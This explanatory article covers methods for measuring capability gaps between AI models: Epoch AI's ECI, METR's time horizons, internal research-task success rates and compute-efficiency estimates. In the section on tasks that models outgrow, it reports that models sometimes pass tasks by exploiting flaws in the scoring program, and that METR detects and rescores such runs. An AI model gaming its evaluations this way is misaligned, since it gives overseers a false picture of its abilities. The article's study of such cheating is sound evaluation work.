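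The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of formula. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, its V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On the benchmarks CAISI selected, some of which are not public, V4 Pro performed more like the older GPT-5.

### Where the intervals come from

The more basic objection to the ECI is that its intervals come from the curve Epoch AI assumed. On the standard S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. This equivalence follows from the formula rather than from studies of AI models, and a different curve would give different distances.

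Ho and colleagues tried one such alternative, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that line, the distance from 50% to 73% is about one and a half times the distance from 73% to 88%. The two versions predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well, though the straight line did very slightly better. We therefore can't determine from the benchmark data which set of distances is right.

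The order of the models and the broad trend would look similar with any reasonable curve. The distance between two particular models depends more on the choice of curve, especially if most of their scores are very high or very low. Mokken scaling, a method from psychology, avoids assuming a particular curve and requires only that better models score higher. But it only ranks the models and doesn't measure the gaps between them.

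Another problem is that designers keep building new benchmarks to separate the current models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the institute had started tracking 22 more benchmarks within about two months, and that seven of the latest 13 fed into the ECI. As a result, most of the tests that measure recent progress were not used to measure earlier progress.

Suppose two models score 30% and 70% on a new benchmark. On the common scale, they are 8 points apart if the benchmark's slope is 0.21 and 21 points apart if it is 0.08. Epoch AI has to infer the slope from other models tested on both this benchmark and others, and there are few of those when a benchmark is new. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them.

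The number of benchmarks also affects the result. If someone split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method would give its questions twice the weight, even though no model's answers had changed. Adding data can also change old scores. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points in an earlier table and 153.1 in its 2026 table.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues removed random subsets of them 100 times and remeasured the yearly progress of the best models each time. In 95% of these trials, yearly progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Random removal is a mild test, however, because if most new benchmarks share a bias, most of the reduced sets will share it too.

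To look for signs that developers train their models to do well on particular tests, they also compared benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. Epoch AI still sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more than others do. If so, the index would understate how far those models are behind the leaders.

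### Did progress speed up in 2024?

These objections matter most in practice to the dispute over how fast AI is progressing. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated the rate at roughly 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it, but advised caution about estimates from before 2023. It also noted that data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

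Ho and colleagues tried their original statistical test for acceleration on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They therefore recommend using it to flag changes for further study.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding approach. Its researchers took four measures, which were the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on a newer version of WeirdML. They fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity in a finite time, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the first three measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On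 WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best and there was no sign of acceleration.

Sceptics have another explanation. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, just as reasoning models did, and a large share of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which are what reasoning models do best. The newer tests also separate models more sharply. By one estimate, their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier tests. If the fit underestimates these slopes, it will overestimate recent progress. For example, two models that score 30% and 70% on a test with a true slope of 0.21 are 8 points apart, but they would seem to be 11 points apart if the fit estimated the slope at 0.15.

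By a rough estimate, the steeper slopes of the newer benchmarks could explain part of the acceleration but probably not all of it. When an analyst removed the part of the older method that pulled slopes together, the newer benchmarks came out about twice as steep as the older ones. If that ratio is right, the published fit understated it by a factor of about 1.3, and correcting for this would reduce the acceleration from 1.95 times to about 1.5. The effect of the shift towards reasoning tasks is harder to estimate, because no formula determines how much programming should count towards general capability.

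Epoch AI's mathematics index avoids some of these problems. It covers a single subject, so a shift from general knowledge to mathematics cannot explain its acceleration, and it uses results on individual questions, each with its own slope. However, only one of its three named benchmarks, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024. The other two are FrontierMath and a set of mock competition problems, so the join between old and new tests could affect this index too. METR's measure also combines several sets of tasks, so it isn't entirely independent evidence either.

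The result on WeirdML gives the sceptics some support, because an index built from one benchmark doesn't have to link old tests to new ones. Epoch AI replies that WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

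The researchers repeated their analysis with four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and their main conclusions held. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so they do not claim to know the exact rate. They also point out that the three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train AI systems for them. Progress in these fields probably did accelerate, though somewhat less than the index shows. There is much less evidence of acceleration in work that is hard to check automatically.

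### More than one kind of ability

All the scales so far give each model a single number. This works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues found that one capability number per model explained about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores in their data.

The exceptions follow a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's models scored higher than predicted and several of Anthropic's scored lower. Ho and coauthors cite an earlier analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. One corresponds to general capability. He called the other "Claudiness", a combination of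 strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

Epoch AI partly deals with this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index. Epoch AI explains that a model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. A highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being excellent in its own field.

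Measuring skills separately requires further assumptions, which can change which skills a model appears to lack. Jo and Wilson analysed the answers of seven open models on eight tasks in four ways. Simple averages and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order, but IRT sometimes put them further apart because it gives more credit for hard questions. The other two methods were meant to identify the skills behind the answers. One attributed poor results in recommending films to weak social reasoning. The other also included lack of world knowledge as a possible cause, and it produced markedly higher estimates of the models' social reasoning.

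A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups. In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI built a version of the index that rates each test-taker on four abilities, and they included nine groups of humans, from the average person to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in its own proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

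The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most. "Fluid intelligence" is based mainly on abstract puzzles, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" on science and mathematics questions, and "agentic capabilities" on long tasks such as software projects. "Legacy QA" is based on old question-answering tests that no one has run on the latest models. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single-ability version did.

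The leading models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, including the committees of experts. But so did every model released since 2023, which suggests that these tests mainly measure broad recall of facts. On long tasks, the best models did about as well as a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they were probably better than the average person but worse than the experts.

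These positions are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. They had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from about six scores. The calculation did not give a single answer until they assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person on abstract puzzles.

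## What does a longer time horizon say about the size of a gap?

Timing people on tasks is another way to put people and models on one scale. METR, a nonprofit, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Durations form a ratio scale, so one model's tasks can be ten or a thousand times as long as another's.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% *time horizon*, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's accompanying blog post of the same title (2025) says the measure uses task length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than finding the skill for any single step.

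### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

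A model then attempts each task six times, using a *harness*, the software that gives it tools and runs it through the task. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length))).

This is the formula behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty. But METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' own scores. Written as odds, the formula becomes

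odds of success = (horizon / task length)^slope.

A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has 4 to 1 odds of success on a half-hour task, or 80%, and 1 to 4 odds on an eight-hour task, or 20%. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. With the same two-hour horizon but a slope of 0.5, the curve falls more gently and the 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes.

METR fits a separate curve to each model, so the slopes can differ. When they do, the size of the gap between two models depends on the success rate we choose. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at 50% success, but about 1.4 times at 80%.

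A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR explains that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

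Running more copies doesn't lengthen the horizon either. If a model solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have shared the work. A long task in METR's sense is one such as debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

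### The gaps METR has measured

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Figures from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
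| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before correction |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | Before correction |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | Before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | Before correction |
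| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | After correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range | After correction |

The corrected value for Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, and the value for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Among the January figures, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's. A ratio above a thousand requires comparison with an older model. Lee compares GPT-5, at about three hours, with GPT-2, from 2019, which could complete tasks of about two seconds, a ratio of 5,400.

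These ratios depend on the tasks METR includes. On the older set, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and GPT-4 had 5.4, a ratio of 26. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's by 35%, so the ratio more than doubled.

Mistakes in the human times matter less, provided they affect all tasks equally. If METR's professionals had taken twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double and the ratio between any two would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. However, the estimated doubling time of the horizons always changed by less than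 10%.

He could not test for one possible error. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. This error would not cancel out, and gaps between strong and weak models would look smaller than they are.

### How long ten doublings take

Ten doublings multiply a time horizon by 1,024, so a thousandfold gap equals about ten doublings of progress at the frontier. METR gives a doubling time of 196 days, about seven months, for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

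| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to a tenfold gap | Time to a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months | 2.4 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 23 months | 5.8 years |

The table also converts a delay between developers into a ratio between their time horizons. If a second developer follows the leader's path six months later, the leader's horizon is about 4 times as long at the fastest of these rates and 1.8 times as long at the slowest. Even at the fastest rate, the second developer would have to be more than two years behind for the leader's horizon to be a thousand times as long.

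The fastest rate is based on less than two years of data. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, gives a more cautious estimate of the recent pace, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from the results, would use a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets, leaving less room to expand it quickly.

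Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gives a similar conversion. If task length doubles with every five ECI points, a thousandfold ratio in task length is about ten doublings, or 50 points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that is about three and a half years of progress.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. In January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, according to Lee.

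The effect is visible in the interval for Opus 4.6, whose upper end is 13 times its lower end. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed that model's estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure presumably predates the March correction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

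Longer tasks would solve part of the problem, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. To get an average, METR would have to find several experienced programmers willing to leave their ordinary work for a month.

Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software to search for such runs, has several people check them, and rescores them where necessary. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours.

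The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The highest estimate is also about nine times the length of the longest tasks Lee describes, so it depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond any task the model attempted. A comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and a rival could show either one far ahead, depending on the scoring rule.

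*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new chart. However, the lengths of the added long tasks are estimates, so the ratio between two very long horizons depends partly on guesses about how long people would take.

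### Does ten times the length mean ten times the ability?

Even a precisely measured horizon might exaggerate differences in ability. Suppose a task consists of many equal steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. With an error rate of 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and with 0.001%, about 69,000. From the first case to the last, the horizon grows a thousandfold while the success rate on a single step rises from 99% to 99.999%.

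Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their horizons can grow a thousandfold without their error rates falling by as much.

There is a related argument about people. The time they need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, by a rule such as

time = 10^(difficulty − ability).

Here each extra unit of difficulty makes a person take ten times as long, and each extra unit of ability makes them ten times as fast. Research on test-taking gives this some support. People's test completion times form roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and in a common statistical model, ability multiplies speed by a constant factor. METR also found that its engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's software. Few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as intelligent, especially since they already knew the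 code.

If the rule holds, a steady rise in a model's ability will produce an exponential rise in its horizon. METR's results fit this pattern, because a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks it solves. The same models on the same tasks would therefore show steady progress on a chart of scores and exponential growth on a chart of horizons.

Treating minutes as equal units of ability leads to strange conclusions. Opus 4.5's time horizon is about 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's is about 719, so the 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. When horizons are measured at 80% success, the gain would be about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe of an upgrade that took three months.

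Counting doublings removes the paradox. The time horizon doubled about 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, compared with about 6.5 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 in the January figures. But this treats every doubling as an equal step, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that they are unequal. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of its length. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

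Part of the 17-fold gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in that easy stretch, so the gap probably represents a smaller improvement than a 17-fold gap between two recent models would. Ratios between models with horizons of several hours are more comparable with one another.

A defender of the literal reading can answer that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a ten-hour task costs them about ten times as much as a one-hour task, regardless of the ability it requires. On this view, exponential growth in horizons is exponential growth in usefulness, even if the models' ability grows steadily.

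This is a reasonable way to value a single task, but the value of a model also depends on how much of the work consists of long tasks. A company whose work consists of separate one-hour tasks gains little when a model's horizon rises from ten hours to a hundred, apart from better reliability. In METR's studies of programmers, AI tools slowed people down by about 20% when horizons were about one hour and sped them up by about 20% when horizons were about five hours, though these results come with many caveats. Some tasks also can't be valued in hours of human work. An average physicist in 1915, for example, might never have arrived at general relativity, however long an employer paid for the attempt.

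### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These lengths are again estimates of the human work required.

We can put these figures into METR's formula, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. But the slope falls from 1.0 to about 0.66, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, how fast the agents appear to improve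 depends on how reliable we need them to be.

Success rates also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring as for writing this code. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

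Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses such data to argue that charts of time horizons are badly misleading about research work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He compares these with the horizons newer models would have if METR's series continued to rise with their ECI scores, which are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, were too long by a factor of more than 100.

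Some of this discrepancy arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a researcher who works on a project every day may finish the same task in a tenth of the time. Naam accepts this but points out that a tenfold difference cannot explain a factor of 33. Some of the remaining factor of about three may be an extrapolation error, since METR never measured the benchmark horizons in his comparison. The rest probably reflects how much messier real work is than a test that a computer can score.

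A constant discrepancy would hardly affect the gaps between systems. If the charts overstated every model's horizon by a factor of 33, the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same, though a forecast of when the frontier reaches some length would be off by about five doubling times. Naam's more important claim is that the discrepancy is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, a lead of several doublings on METR's tasks would be a much smaller lead in research. But his evidence covers only four months at one company, and the rough calculation above suggests that the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's.

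METR had already warned against much of what Naam criticises. It says on its tracker page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, because real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So one model's horizons can differ a thousandfold between two kinds of work, a larger gap than any between the current models on METR's chart.

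Forecasters have drawn different conclusions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* allowed for a large difference between benchmark tasks and real ones. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports his remark and traces the wider alarm mainly to METR's finding that AI assistance was speeding up research at Anthropic.

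METR's November update tests some of the work that its earlier tasks left out. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the move towards such tasks, said the poor results did not surprise him. The value of a new research direction may take months to become clear, which makes it hard to train models to choose one.

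## How is a gap expressed in computing power, and what does more of it buy?

Computing power is an input to building an AI system, while ratings, benchmark scores and time horizons measure what the system achieves. A thousandfold gap in computing power is well defined, but it is much less certain how much better the resulting model will be.

*Training compute* is the number of operations that computers carry out while adjusting a model's parameters. Researchers usually estimate it as

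training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Developers of leading models rarely publish both numbers, so outsiders often have to guess.

### Effective compute

Two developers can spend the same number of operations and get very different models, because one has better methods or better data. If developer A reaches a given capability with a third of the operations that developer B needs, A has an *efficiency gain* of 3 over B. Epoch AI combines the two quantities into *effective compute*:

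effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

Suppose B trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and A trains one with 10²⁶, ten times as many. If A's methods are also three times as efficient, A has 30 times B's effective compute. With its own methods, B would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match A's model.

Effective compute covers only training, not the computation a system uses when it works on a task. That computation can greatly improve performance. For example, search made AlphaGo Zero's network more than 2,100 rating points stronger without further training.

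We can get a rough idea of what effective compute is worth from Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale underlies the ECI. They found that capability rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*.

Here *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share their methods and data. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 ECI points. By the paper's formula for converting capability to time horizons, it also makes the horizon about four times as long. A thousandfold gap in effective compute would then produce a gap of about 28 ECI points and a seventyfold gap in time horizon. The three generations gave values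 of *k* from 0.12 to 0.20, so ten times the compute could add anywhere from 7 to 11 points.

### How fast methods improve

There are two common ways to estimate progress in efficiency from released models. One is to choose a level of capability and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This is simple, but few models reach any given level, and comparing a single pair of them can give an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, methods would become five times as efficient every month, or 244 million times as efficient every year.

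The other way is to fit a statistical model to many releases. Ho and colleagues first used *k* to work out how much of the rise in capability came from compute, then attributed the rest to methods. Methods improved capability by about 0.3 units a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The estimate is fourfold with the value of *k* from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold with the value from Llama 3.1, because a lower *k* attributes less of the rise to compute and more to methods.

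An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated progress at threefold a year by assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. This assumption is clearly false, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting it might make progress as much as nine times slower. The uncertainty ranges in the studies that Epoch AI reviewed run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. None of these studies properly covers *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, because there is too little public data on how much compute it takes.

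The review guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If two developers spend the same amount but one is a year behind in methods, their effective compute could therefore differ by a factor of 2 to 50.

A rate of tenfold a year also looks suspiciously high over longer periods. It would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and doesn't look that different in design. One possible explanation is better training data. In September 2026, Patel and Han reported a small experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* that separated the effect of better data from that of better models. They compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. They also compared a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from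 pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a far larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. Data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

### Gains that grow with scale

Another explanation is that some methods help large models more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with methods from different years. They measured the *loss*, a model's average error in predicting the next token, and subtracted the part that no model can avoid. The LSTM, a network design common before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, the design that replaced it, to reach a loss of 3.4. It needed 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes larger models.

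This happens whenever two methods improve with compute at different rates. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as compute^(−0.08) with the old method and compute^(−0.10) with the new one. To match the new method at compute *C*, the old one needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.10/0.08) = *C*^1.25. The efficiency gain is therefore proportional to *C*^0.25, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute.

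Most other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested had small effects that did not depend on scale. They also overlapped, so combining all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer in a small model gave a 7.9-fold gain, rather than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. However, their largest models had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets are several orders of magnitude larger than those in their experiments, so a slightly different slope in the small models would change the total considerably.

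If they are right, effective compute doesn't have a single value even when we know everything about both models. Suppose two developers apply the same new method from the example above, and one uses 100 times as much compute as the other. The gap in effective compute is a factor of 100 relative to the new method, but 100^1.25, or about 316, relative to the old one, because the larger developer also gets a larger efficiency gain. The choice of reference can even determine whether there is any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers.

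The sensible reference for comparing current developers is a method that both could use today. Gains over a design from 2012 are a poor measure of the gap between the developers.

### Differences between developers

The most detailed evidence on how much developers differ in efficiency comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these use while answering. Then they fitted the regression

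ln(odds of a correct answer) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. The "period" term captures progress that all developers share, and the "developer" term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For instance, the period term is 0.69 higher for the last third of the sample than for the first, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute.

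| Source of the difference | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress between the first and last thirds of the period | 7.5 times |
| Most efficient developers compared with small developers | up to 61 times |
| 90th compared with 10th percentile of models, allowing for date and developer | 41 times |
| Training compute of the top model, from first to last third | nearly 5,000 times |

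The factor of 61 calls for caution because the baseline is a group of small developers, many of them non-profits. Microsoft and Nvidia, at the top, are represented in these data mainly by small, efficient models. The regression's coefficients put Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at roughly 6, 9, 10 and 13 times the baseline, so the largest gap among these four is only about twofold. Even that gap could be due to chance, since the standard error for OpenAI alone corresponds to a factor of more than seven in either direction.

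The differences between models are more surprising. Models still differ in efficiency by a factor of 41 after accounting for the developer and the date. Some of this must be noise in the compute estimates, or fine-tuning for tasks unlike MMLU-Pro, but it suggests that efficiency depends as much on the particular model as on the company that trained it. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap between the same percentiles was a factor of 186.

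These factors are less certain than they look because they all depend on the return to compute. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the data to the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficient on compute fell from 0.79 to 0.47. Using that group's coefficients raises the estimate of shared progress from 7.5 times to about 51 times, while using those for the 61 smaller models lowers it to 1.7 times.

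The researchers conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier. The top model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the top model in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. That rise multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 13, and the growth in compute alone would have multiplied them by 18. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, but the main conclusions held when the researchers excluded all models with estimates from that source.

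Reasoning models may have changed this. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, yet it scores 24 points higher on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 points, GPT-5 has about 400 times GPT-4's effective compute, and better methods and data account for a factor of about 130, or roughly 7.5 per year. The estimate for GPT-5's compute is speculative, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than six for compute to account for even half of the increase, measured in orders of magnitude.

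### A hundred times the compute for one point

Large differences in efficiency can almost cancel large differences in spending. Epoch AI's table contains an extreme example.

| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 | 144.4 to 154.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
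| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ (likely) | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |

Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored one point higher, a difference well within the uncertainty. If the two models had been trained with equally good methods, Grok 4 should have scored about 19 points higher. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek-V3.2 used its training compute about 90 times as efficiently.

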